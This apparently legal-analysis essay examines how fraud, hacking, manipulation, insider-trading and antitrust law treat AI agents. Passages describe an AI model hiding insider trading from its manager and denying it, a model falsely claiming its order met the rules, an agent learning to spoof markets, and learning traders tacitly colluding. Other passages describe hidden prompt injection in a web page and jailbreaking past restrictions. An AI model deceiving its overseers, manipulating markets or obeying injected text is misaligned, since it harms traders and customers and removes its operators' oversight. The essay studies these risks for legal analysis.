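In the table sale, software made the false statement and a person believed it. If an AI agent also runs the sawmill's sales desk, the furniture maker's invented timber offer misleads only software, which traditional fraud law does not protect. The first cases in which judges had to decide how to treat machines involved a car park and a cash dispenser.

### A car park and a cash machine

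In *Davies v. Flackett* (1973), an English motorist drove out of an automatic car park without paying while someone held up the barrier. Prosecutors charged him with obtaining a financial advantage by deception. The magistrates dismissed the charge, and the Divisional Court agreed. Lawyers later cited the case for the rule that a machine has no mind and so cannot be deceived. The facts were a poor test of that rule, because lifting a barrier by hand gives the machine no information.

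The rule mattered more once businesses replaced clerks with websites. Someone who typed another person's card number into an automated order form had arguably deceived nobody. Prosecutors could charge theft if the website supplied goods, but often had no suitable charge if it supplied a service.

The High Court of Australia dealt with theft from a cash machine in *Kennison v. Daire* (1986). Kennison had closed his bank account but kept his card, and he used it to withdraw $200. The machine was offline and could not check his account, and the bank had programmed it to pay anyone with a card and the matching PIN when it was offline. Larceny requires taking property without the owner's consent, and Kennison argued that the bank had consented through its machine. The court held that the machine could not consent for the bank, and that no rule required judges to treat it as a person with authority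 to decide.

This reasoning works well for banknotes but does little to help the sawmill, which lost money by agreeing to a lower price. It is also hard to reconcile with contract law. A court that followed both *Kennison* and *Quoine* could find that the mill's software can sell timber but cannot consent to handing it over.

### The British and German provisions

Parliament removed the difficulty for England, Wales and Northern Ireland in the Fraud Act 2006. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a representation that they know is, or might be, untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. Nobody has to believe the representation or lose anything. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", with or without human intervention. This includes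 an AI agent that answers a sawmill's email.

Germany created a separate offence in 1986. Ordinary fraud, in section 263 of its Criminal Code, requires a person who gives up property because of a mistake. The new offence, section 263a, instead punishes anyone who seeks an unlawful gain and damages another's property by influencing the result of data processing. The offender can do this by setting up a program incorrectly, using incorrect or incomplete data, using data without authorisation, or interfering with the processing in some other unauthorised way.

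German courts keep computer fraud close to ordinary fraud by asking whether the same conduct would have deceived a human in the computer's place. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice added that this imaginary human checks only what the computer checks. This test is easy to apply to a cash machine, which checks a card, a PIN and perhaps a balance, but much harder with an AI agent, which may take account of anything it reads.

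A human buyer who lied to the sawmill's AI agent about a cheaper quote could be guilty under either law, although a German prosecutor would have to show that the lie caused a loss. But both laws require a dishonest person. If the furniture maker's agent invented the quote and no human knew, there is no offender, even though section 2(5) covers deceiving the mill's software.

### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

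The US wire fraud statute punishes schemes to obtain money or property through false pretences sent by electronic communication, and it has no clause about machines. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the falsehood must be material, which generally means capable of influencing the decision of whoever receives it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone relied on it.

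*United States v. Peraire-Bueno* tested this law on a scheme in which software made every decision for the side that lost money. In April 2023, brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from traders who used automated software on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Computers called validators add transactions to Ethereum in blocks, and the order within a block affects who profits. The traders ran "sandwich bots". When such a bot detects a pending purchase, it buys the same token first, lets the purchase push up the price, and immediately sells.

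The brothers had acquired 16 validators, according to ForkLog. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) recounts that they placed eight bait transactions, and the bots bundled their own trades around them. A validator using MEV-Boost software is not supposed to see a block's contents until it has signed a header, a summary that commits it to the block. The brothers' validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay, the software that held the contents, released the block without checking those fields. The brothers then replaced their bait purchases with sales, leaving the bots with tokens they could not resell at a profit. The exchange took about 12 seconds.

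Prosecutors argued that the brothers had lied twice, first by offering purchases they meant to replace and then by sending the invalid signature. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that prosecutor Danielle Kudla said at a 2026 hearing that nearly every step was meant to trick the bots. The owners had testified that they would not have let the bots make the trades if they had known what would happen.

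The defence argued, in effect, that nobody can lie to code. James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, said that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of trades, and that neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service. Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether the automatic penalty the brothers had incurred for the invalid signature worked like a rule. Looby called it only a "disincentive". Kudla answered that, according to its specifications, MEV-Boost was designed to stop validators from modifying blocks, and that its maker had fixed the bug within 24 hours. In an earlier motion, which the law firm Steptoe has published, the brothers also argued that they had no fair notice that their conduct was criminal.

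The jury found the case difficult too. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* observes that the jurors had to decide who, if anyone, the brothers had defrauded, rather than what had happened. According to FindLaw, two of the three alleged victims never came forward. The jurors repeatedly asked for definitions of words such as "misleading" before they deadlocked, and Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025.

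On 16 November 2026, the judge acquitted both brothers of all charges. She found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never read them. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* adds that she found nothing false in the trades themselves, and that no regulated market's rules had forbidden them. She did not decide whether the brothers had acted morally or committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged.

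Clarke's reasoning about the fields does not amount to a rule that software cannot be deceived. Chowdhary summarises it as meaning that a lie nobody relies on cannot be material, but *Neder* requires only that a falsehood be capable of influence. Two numbers that a program never reads fail even that test, though a number it read and acted on might pass. Prosecutors also had a reasonable counter-argument. The relay released the block because it had received a signed header, so the header as a whole had an effect even if the two zeros did not.

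The case is over because, under *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977), prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury has deadlocked.

### Borrowing from Mango Markets

Looby relied on *United States v. Eisenberg*, an earlier case in the same New York court. The case concerned Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform whose software automatically lent against whatever users had deposited or earned there. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the value of his holdings, then used them as collateral to withdraw about $110 million in other people's cryptocurrency. A jury convicted him of wire fraud and two commodities offences in April 2024.

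Eisenberg had not spoken to anyone at Mango, so prosecutors had to find a false statement in what he did on the platform. They argued that by taking a loan, he implied that he meant to repay it and that his collateral was genuine. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes such claims of implicit misrepresentation as one way prosecutors have tried to charge conduct that is hard to fit into manipulation law. The defence replied that he had used the software as designed.

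Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud in May 2025. Mango had no terms that required borrowers to repay or forbade what Eisenberg did, so the judge found no evidence that Eisenberg had made a false representation to the platform. The judge overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district.

Prosecutors appealed, arguing that the judge had "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They could appeal because a jury had already convicted Eisenberg of wire fraud, and an appeals court can restore that verdict without a second trial.

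Neither acquittal establishes that US law allows people to lie to computers. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a civil case about a hacker who traded on stolen earnings figures, the federal appeals court for New York held that misrepresenting one's identity to get into a computer is deceptive. The court was less sure that exploiting a weakness in code is deceptive, because it might be mere theft. The brothers' invalid signature looks more like exploiting a weakness, while a message that pretends to come from an AI agent's user looks more like misrepresenting one's identity.

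### Instructions hidden in a web page

AI agents are vulnerable to such messages because they cannot reliably separate their user's instructions from other text they read. A website's owner can include instructions, invisible to human visitors, for a visiting agent to do something its user never asked for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent is comparing hinges, and hidden text on one seller's page leads it to buy there at twice the market price.

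If the agent recommends the seller and a manager approves the order, the seller has misled the manager in the ordinary way. American tort law holds a liar responsible for a falsehood they expect someone else to pass on, and a court could treat the software as the messenger. If the agent pays without approval, only software has processed the text. A court could still find that the seller deceived the furniture maker, since a lie told to a company's human buyer counts as a lie to the company. Contract law already attributes what electronic agents do to the people or companies using them, and such a ruling would extend similar treatment to fraud.

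The content of the hidden text also matters. A false claim that the hinges have passed a safety test is a misrepresentation, whoever reads it. A bare order to choose this seller is neither true nor false, so Looby's argument about the bait transactions would apply. Text that poses as a message from the manager falls in between, because it implies that the manager wrote it. Section 2(5) of the Fraud Act should cover this, since it extends to anything that implies a representation. The German offence could also cover the bare order, as an unauthorised influence on the processing. But the courts' comparison with a human makes this doubtful, because a human buyer might believe a forged note from the manager but would hardly obey a stranger's order to pay double.

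An American prosecutor would have a stronger case against the hinge seller than against the Peraire-Bueno brothers, as long as the hidden text stated or implied something false. In the brothers' case the relay ignored the false fields, but the hidden text changed what the agent bought, which rerunning the agent without the text could confirm. Clarke also relied on Ethereum being "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", and an ordinary hardware shop is not like that.

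A civil claim for fraud is harder, because the furniture maker must show justifiable reliance. In *Field v. Mans* (1995), a bankruptcy case, the Supreme Court explained that whether reliance is justifiable depends on the qualities of the particular victim, not on what a reasonable person would have believed. It is unclear whose qualities count when an agent is deceived. The agent may be easily misled, while the manager, who would have dismissed the text at once, never saw it. The furniture maker as a company may have known that agents follow stray instructions and given this one a payment card anyway.

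That last point should not help the seller much. Someone who hides text from humans so that only software will act on it is exploiting a known weakness, and a victim's carelessness is generally no defence to deliberate fraud. A court might be less sympathetic to the furniture maker if the same text had been in plain view and the company had ignored warnings about its agent. The company may not need to prove fraud if it only wants its money back, because a seller who caused the agent's mistake would have difficulty enforcing the contract.

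### Is tricking an AI system hacking?

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a user who words a request to get past an AI system's content restrictions can be guilty of unauthorised access under the CFAA. On this view, the restrictions are a gate in the sense of *Van Buren*, and the user obtains information by getting through it, even if the system generates that information on the spot. Kilovaty compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website to reach restricted records. An odd string of symbols at the end of a request can help prove that the user acted on purpose.

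Kilovaty acknowledges a problem with the argument. The legal scholar Orin Kerr distinguishes a real barrier, which the hacking law protects, from a mere "speed bump", and it is hard to say which an AI system's restrictions are. Many are tendencies the model learned in training, and they can fail when a user rephrases a request. The comparison with SQL injection is strongest when a trick exposes somebody's private records and weakest when it produces an offensive paragraph.

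The hinge seller is less like a hacker than Kilovaty's user, because the agent came to the seller's website and the seller entered nobody's computer. Another part of the CFAA may cover some hidden instructions without any proof of access. It punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. That could include text that makes an agent delete its user's files, but probably not text that makes it overpay for hinges, since the Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems.

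Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, and Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, debated the question on a panel in May 2024. Calo said hacking has traditionally meant bypassing a security protocol, according to the transcript in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (2024). He cited a gambler who found that pressing a series of buttons on an electronic slot machine improved the odds of winning. The casino called this a break-in, but the court disagreed.

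Calo did not want to stretch the definition to cover every trick, because a traveller who wore make-up to confuse facial recognition at an airport would then be guilty of a crime. He also thought the present law let companies release products that are too easy to fool. He suggested that the FTC could treat weak resistance to such manipulation as an unfair business practice, which would put pressure on the developer of the purchasing agent as well as the hinge seller. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, which Calo wrote with experts in machine learning and security, warns that unclear law could also deter researchers from looking for flaws.

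Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, another panellist, gave an example of that danger. The New York Times had sent ChatGPT tens of thousands of queries to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit, and OpenAI responded by accusing the newspaper of hacking.

Cohn would keep tricks out of hacking law entirely, because people who fool a system reveal what its makers need to fix. Calo asked whether she would defend someone who altered a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it and crashed. She replied that there were other ways to make that illegal. She is right about the stop sign, since endangering traffic is a crime whether or not a computer is involved. For the overpriced hinges, the obvious alternative charge is fraud. Her answer is therefore more convincing in England, where the fraud statute expressly covers false statements to machines, than in the United States, where prosecutors would have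 to persuade a court that fraud law covers them.

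## Market manipulation and insider trading

Prosecutors in the Ethereum and Mango Markets cases struggled to point to a false statement. Under market manipulation law, they do not always need one, because an order to buy or sell can mislead other traders without any words. But several of the law's rules apply only if the person who placed the order had a particular purpose.

Suppose a sawmill wants protection against falling prices. It offers to sell 100 lumber futures, contracts that fix a price today for lumber delivered later. Other traders see the large offer, expect the price to drop and lower their own prices. A minute later, a customer buys all the mill's stock, so the mill no longer needs the protection and cancels its offer. It has done nothing wrong. A speculator who places the same order, planning to cancel it once the price has dipped, commits a crime, even though the exchange's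 records of the two orders would look identical.

### What the American rules require

The United States relies mainly on four rules to police market manipulation and insider trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the first, which covers securities such as shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the other three, which come from the Commodity Exchange Act and cover commodities and futures. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges.

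| Rule | What it prohibits | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Fraud and manipulation in trading securities | Scienter, meaning intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Most courts accept extreme recklessness in civil cases |
| Price manipulation | Causing an artificial price | Specific intent to cause it |
| Rule 180.1 | Deceptive or manipulative schemes | Intent or recklessness |
| Spoofing | Bidding or offering with a plan to cancel | Intent to cancel the order before anyone accepts it |

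An artificial price is one that does not reflect genuine supply and demand. Specific intent means that the trader aimed to create such a price. Knowing that a trade would move the market is not enough, since any large trade does that.

Congress banned spoofing on futures exchanges in 2010. Under the CFTC's guidance, recklessness is not enough, so a trader who carelessly places orders and then cancels them is not spoofing. No separate statute bans spoofing in shares, so the SEC relies on Rule 10b-5 and a provision against trading to induce others to buy or sell.

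### An agent that learns to cancel

Suppose a trading firm trains an AI agent in a simulated market for lumber futures and rewards it only for profit. The order book, the list of open bids and offers, shows buyers bidding for 12 contracts at $599 and sellers offering 12 at $603. For simplicity, each contract covers one unit of lumber.

| Step | What the agent does | How other traders respond |
|---|---|---|
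| 1 | Bids for 5 contracts at $600 and offers 100 at $604 | They see 112 contracts for sale and only 17 wanted, and expect the price to fall. One sells the agent 5 at $600 |
| 2 | Cancels the offer of 100 | The book returns to normal |
| 3 | Offers its 5 contracts at $602 and bids for 100 at $598 | They see 112 wanted and only 17 for sale, and expect the price to rise. One buys the 5 at $602 |
| 4 | Cancels the bid for 100 | The book returns to normal |

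The agent makes $10 without being told how. At first it tries orders more or less at random. Suppose that a bid for 5 contracts at $600 finds a seller 20% of the time, but 60% of the time when the agent also has a large offer to sell open. Buying 5 contracts at $1 below the middle of the market is worth $5, so the average reward is $1 without the large offer and $3 with it. Suppose also that someone accepts the large offer 0.5% of the time, which leaves the agent with an unintended position that costs it $200. This reduces the average reward by $1, to $2, which is still double the reward without the large offer. Cancelling the offer faster reduces the risk that someone accepts it. Training therefore strengthens the agent's tendency both to place large orders and to cancel them quickly.

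These numbers are invented, but researchers have seen the behaviour in simulations. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a trading program whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing if it could place and cancel orders at a chosen price.

The agent placed orders, cancelled them and misled other traders, which completes the conduct part of the offence. A spoofing claim fails because it requires intent to cancel, and no person at the firm had any plan for those orders when the agent placed them. A price manipulation claim fails because it requires specific intent to create an artificial price, which nobody had. If the agent had traded shares, a claim under Rule 10b-5 would fail for lack of scienter unless a court found extreme recklessness.

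Rule 180.1 gives the CFTC its best chance of holding a firm liable for its AI agent's spoofing, because the rule requires only recklessness. A firm that rewards the agent for profit alone and never checks for spoofing is ignoring a risk described in published research. But a firm has a good defence if it penalised suspicious cancellations in training and tested the agent, yet still missed the pattern.

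The Commodity Exchange Act also makes a company responsible for what an "official, agent, or other person" does for it within the scope of the job. The company would be liable if a human trader spoofed without its knowledge, but the provision does not obviously cover software.

The firm's position gets much worse once somebody there notices what the agent is doing. Suppose the head of trading reads a report showing that the agent's large orders almost never lead to a trade, and switches the agent on again the next morning, knowing what will happen to those orders. Because the spoofing statute refers to an intent to cancel, not an intent to mislead, a prosecutor could argue that this knowledge is enough to establish intent.

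### How prosecutors proved intent in *Coscia*

In the leading spoofing case, a human designed the strategy. In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. One cycle in the copper market, selling high and buying back lower, took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated such cycles tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks and made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he received three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017).

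The most direct evidence came from the programmer, Jeremiah Park, who testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were meant to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as the small order was complete or anyone accepted part of a large one.

Trading records supported this account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. According to one study, only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the ratio for other traders ranged from roughly 0.9 to 2.6.

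Coscia's lawyers argued that nothing concrete separated him from other high-frequency traders, who cancel 98% of their orders. The court answered that the difference lies in the trader's intent when placing the order. An honest trader cancels because of something that happens afterwards, whereas a spoofer never wants the order filled. When the CFTC had asked Coscia why his program cancelled large orders but not small ones, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." This was a poor excuse because he had commissioned the program, but the owner of an agent that taught itself to spoof could truthfully say something similar.

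For a learned strategy, investigators would still have the fill rates and cancellation times, but they would need something to replace Park's account of what the large orders were for. They could rerun the agent in the same simulated market without the small order. If it then stopped placing the large order, that order was probably there only to help the small one. They could also check whether the agent cancels the large order whenever a trade against it becomes likely. These tests can distinguish a decoy from an honest order that the agent cancelled because the market changed.

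Evidence of anyone's intent at the firm would have to come from records of how people trained and supervised the agent, such as the reward they chose, their test results, compliance warnings and messages in which they decided to keep a profitable strategy. A reward for moving the price would be nearly as damaging as Coscia's request for a decoy, but one for profit alone would prove little because every trading firm wants profit.

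Even when a trader clearly intended to spoof, the programmer who wrote the software is hard to convict. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) describes two other early American spoofing prosecutions. Aleksandr Milrud pleaded guilty to recruiting and coordinating traders overseas, and Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty after prosecutors accused him of using an algorithm designed to spoof. Prosecutors then charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Sarao. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury deadlocked on the charges of aiding and abetting, and prosecutors dropped the case. The developer of a general-purpose trading agent, who has never discussed spoofing with a customer, would be even harder to convict.

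### The European test of misleading effects

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 first defines manipulation by its effect on the market. Under Article 12, manipulation includes any order or trade that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures a price at an abnormal or artificial level. The article specifically mentions orders and cancellations by algorithmic trading strategies. A trader can defend some of this conduct by showing a legitimate reason and compliance with a market practice that the regulator has accepted.

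On this definition, the lumber agent's firm has manipulated the market even if everyone there was asleep when the agent traded. The firm is a legal person, the orders were its own, and they misled other traders. Purpose still matters a little, because an offer to sell sends a false signal only if the trader does not want to sell. But a regulator can judge this from the agent's behaviour. An agent that offers 100 contracts thousands of times and withdraws the offer whenever a buyer comes close is not a willing seller.

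The Court of Appeal had already interpreted an earlier British law this way in *Winterflood Securities v FSA* (2010), holding that a firm could commit market abuse without intending to mislead anyone. Britain kept the EU regulation in its own law after Brexit.

Intent matters again when the penalty is prison. A separate EU directive requires member states to make market manipulation a crime only if it is serious and intentional. Britain's criminal offence of creating a misleading impression of a market also depends on the person's state of mind. European regulators can therefore fine a firm for what its software did, but criminal punishment is reserved for people who acted intentionally or, under some offences, recklessly. The drawback is that an honest firm can commit market abuse by accident.

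The difference also affects agents that promote investments. Fodouop and Ndiaye (2025), in *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto*, describe Terminal of Truths, an AI agent with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. An anonymous developer created a token in honour of the agent's invented religion and sent it millions of them. The agent promoted the token, the price soared, and the agent became a millionaire on paper. Fodouop and Ndiaye warn that the lack of intent may leave victims in such cases without a fraud claim. Under the EU's 2023 law on crypto-assets, it is manipulation to hold a token, promote it in the media and profit from the effect without disclosing the holding. This rule doesn't require a lie, but a regulator would still need to find a person or company behind the agent.

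### Manipulation with genuine orders

An agent can also distort prices without placing orders it plans to cancel. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a simulated market where large trades move the price less, per contract, than small ones. A trade of *v* contracts shifts the price by θ × *v*^0.1, where θ is a constant. If one contract moves the price by 1 cent, ten separate one-contract purchases raise it by 10 cents, but a single sale of ten contracts lowers it by only about 1.3 cents. A trader can therefore profit by buying slowly to push the price up and then selling quickly, if trading costs are low enough.

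The agent had 21 trading steps and had to finish with no holdings, so any expected profit had to come from its own effect on the price. When prices were moderately volatile, it found profitable strategies by trial and error, without being given the formula. It did better than a conventional method that was given the formula but had to estimate the constants from the same amount of data. Neither method worked when volatility was high.

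These trades are not spoofing, because every order is executed. The American rule on price manipulation covers their effect, but it requires that someone wanted an artificial price. The experiment is better evidence of what such agents can do than of what they would do at an ordinary firm, because moving the price was the only way to succeed at the task. If a firm trained an agent on that task, the training would be good evidence that the firm wanted an artificial price.

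Several agents can together distort prices even when none of them is pushing prices up or down. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which two AI traders knew what an asset was worth and other participants did not. When such traders compete, each trades heavily on what it knows, so the price moves close to the true value and their profits shrink. A cartel would trade less, keep the price further from the true value and earn more.

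Each AI trader kept a table with an estimate of how profitable each possible trade would be in each situation. After every trade, it updated one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The traders started by choosing mostly at random and gradually shifted to the trades with the highest estimates. They could not communicate, and their only goal was their own profit. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each market setting and stopped each one once both strategies had stayed the same for a million consecutive periods. This took about 20 million to 50 billion periods.

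To measure the result, Dou and colleagues compared the traders' profits with two benchmarks:

collusion score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If competitors would earn $100, a cartel would earn $120 and the AI traders earned $115, the score would be 0.75. The average score was between 0 and 1 at every tested level of random trading, so the AI traders earned more on average than competitors would.

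The AI traders reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading and enough other investors who did not react to news, the AI traders could tell from the last price whether someone had traded heavily. They learned to hold back while prices stayed calm and to trade heavily after a sharp move, which punished any trader that had stopped holding back. When random trading made prices hard to interpret, both made the same mistake. If a heavy trade lost money by chance, the trader gave that trade a low estimated value and stopped trying it, so it never corrected the estimate. Both traders became too cautious, which increased their profits.

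Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say did not exist. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion". Whether competition law requires an agreement is a separate question. But whatever the behavior is called, it did harm by making prices less accurate and making it harder for others to trade without moving them.

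No American or European manipulation rule clearly covers this. The AI traders sent no false signals, because they would have completed every order. They traded less than they would have under competition, but traders have no general duty to trade on what they know. The European test works well for the lumber agent, but applying it here would require a regulator to call a price artificial because some traders had limited their trading.

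The simulation used a simple learning method, and real markets would change long before 20 million periods had passed. Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. In an earlier version of the paper, they also say that using the same algorithm makes both kinds of collusion easier. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the related concern that agents built on the same model may make the same errors at the same time.

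### Insider trading

Insider trading law depends on what the trader knew. Rule 10b-5 covers people who trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty of trust. It also covers people who trade on a tip if they knew, or should have known, that the insider breached such a duty by giving it. Under a related SEC rule, a trade counts as "on the basis of" inside information if the trader was aware of the information at the time.

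Suppose an investment firm lets its trading agent read its email. A partner receives the confidential terms of a takeover, and overnight the agent reads the message and buys shares in the target. The partner knew about the takeover but not the trade, and nobody else at the firm knew about either.

The SEC rule gives companies a defence if the "individual making the investment decision" was unaware of the information and the company had reasonable policies to prevent insider trading, but here no individual made the decision. A court could conclude that the defence is unavailable or treat whoever deployed the agent as the decision-maker. Even then, a firm that let a trading agent read messages about takeovers would struggle to show its policies were reasonable. The firm could still argue that it lacked scienter, because the only person who knew about the takeover never meant to trade. The EU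 regulation has a similar defence, which also assumes that a natural person made the decision.

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on AI and insider trading. GPT-4 played a trader at an imaginary investment company. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly, and a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it bought the shares in most runs and then almost always gave the manager a different reason for the trade. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, GPT-4 usually denied it.

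The false report keeps the manager, the only human supervising the agent, from learning about the trade, and a prosecutor would need to prove that the manager knew about it.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, disputes that the experiment revealed an intention to deceive. The researchers had supplied the role and the pressure, and changing the instructions changed how often the model made the trade. The model also picked its words partly at random from likely continuations. Shkolnikov compares this to a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The program trades and hides it a quarter of the time without intending to deceive anyone.

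Shkolnikov proposes a better test, which compares a lie that protects the profit (denying a trade that took place) with one that gains nothing (admitting to a trade that never happened). If a model prefers only the useful lie, the advantage of misleading someone probably influences its choice. In Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open models, some behaviour that looked deceptive did not have a deceptive cause, but in other tests, what the recipient knew did affect the model's preference for a false answer. A court would need this second kind of evidence to treat an agent's false report as intentional.

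*When Agents Collude* (2026) still uses the scenario. Its grading instructions count a trader's report as honest if it mentions the insider tip, and as deceptive if it credits "information from Sally" without saying that this was inside information. Securities law also treats some half-truths as fraud.

### Tests of newer models

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two current Claude models on lawful trading tasks in a simulated market. The models sometimes traded with themselves but never triggered the alerts for spoofing. Trading with oneself can create a false impression of activity, but the American ban on such "wash sales" generally requires an intention to avoid real market risk, so an accidental match is not an offence.

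*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models obey simpler trading rules, such as limits on daily price movements and bans on selling borrowed shares. Each model started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days, during which the price jumped by about 15% and later fell by about as much. The simulated exchange rejected 8.9% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Astra's rate is low partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, and those sessions counted as having no rejections. All three models had more orders rejected when told to maximise profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules.

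The test shows a problem with using an agent's notes as evidence, though it did not cover manipulation or insider trading. In one run, an older DeepSeek model wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, well beyond the 10% limit, then tried to sell at that price and stated that its order complied with every rule. The same note from a human trader would be strong evidence of a knowing violation. In a separate test, Claude Fable checked other models' orders and approved more illegal ones when it could also read the models' explanations. A firm that uses one AI system to supervise another should therefore make the supervisor check the order itself.

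An exchange can enforce a price limit by rejecting orders outside it, with no need to prove intent, but it cannot enforce the ban on spoofing this way because a single large order may be legitimate.

### What regulators have said and done

Regulators have mostly responded by telling firms to control their software. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It added that the models could manipulate markets or collude without their managers intending or knowing it. In August 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of how trading firms control their algorithms. EU and British rules already require these firms to have effective controls to prevent their systems from being used for market abuse.

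In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual report that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed their authority, or harm investors and markets because of badly designed rewards. The lumber agent fits the last of these risks well. CFTC staff had said in December 2024 that existing rules apply to firms whether or not they use AI.

The SEC has become less active on new rules. Dou and colleagues note that its former chair, Gary Gensler, had warned that high-frequency trading programs were already cooperating without human input. In June 2025, after Gensler left, the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on brokers and advisers whose technology puts their own interests ahead of their customers'. The rule would not have changed the state-of-mind requirement for manipulation.

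The best-known American cases on manipulation by algorithm, including *Coscia*, concern strategies that people designed. The closest precedent for software that trades in ways nobody wanted is the SEC's case against the brokerage Knight Capital. In August 2012, a faulty update at Knight sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 under a rule that requires brokers with direct access to the market to have reasonable risk controls, but did not accuse it of manipulation.

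The SEC could use the market access rule, which it enforced against Knight Capital, against a broker whose agent had learned to spoof on its own, without proving that anyone intended it. But the rule covers brokers, not every company that runs a trading agent. It also penalizes brokers for weak controls, not for the harm to other traders, who would still have to prove someone's state of mind to recover their losses under Rule 10b-5. A broker with reasonable controls has not broken the rule, even if its agent spoofed the market.

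## Price fixing without an agreement

The AI traders that Dou and colleagues simulated kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating, and no rule on market manipulation clearly covered them. Competition law exists to stop rivals from cooperating at their customers' expense, but its rules on price fixing punish only agreements, so high prices alone don't break them.

### What counts as an agreement

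Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech in May 2026, that a violation requires "a meeting of the minds". Price fixing between competitors is illegal per se, meaning that courts do not ask whether it did harm. People can go to prison for it, and prosecutors need not prove that defendants knew it was a crime.

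Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without a full agreement, for instance by telling each other what they plan to charge. This category is broader than agreements, but it still requires some contact between the companies. The EU's Court of Justice has held since the 1970s that companies may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do.

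If two furniture makers watch each other's websites and each decides not to cut prices because a cut would only start a price war, neither has broken either law. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and customers may pay as much under it as they would to a cartel.

Software can help keep prices high in three ways, and only the last falls completely outside the law. Competitors can agree on prices and use programs to carry out the deal. They can all buy the same vendor's pricing tool. Or each can run its own AI agent, and the agents can learn to keep prices high without communicating.

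David Topkins, the defendant in *United States v. Topkins*, sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. He and other sellers agreed on prices for certain posters, and he wrote code that made his pricing software follow the agreement. He pleaded guilty in 2015. Prosecutors needed no new theory, because people had made the agreement and used software to carry it out. A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* (2026) notes that courts have not yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

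### Competitors that share a pricing tool

Lawyers picture a shared pricing tool as a wheel, with the vendor as the hub, its contracts with customers as the spokes, and an agreement among the customers as the rim. Without that agreement, the contracts are only a set of software purchases.

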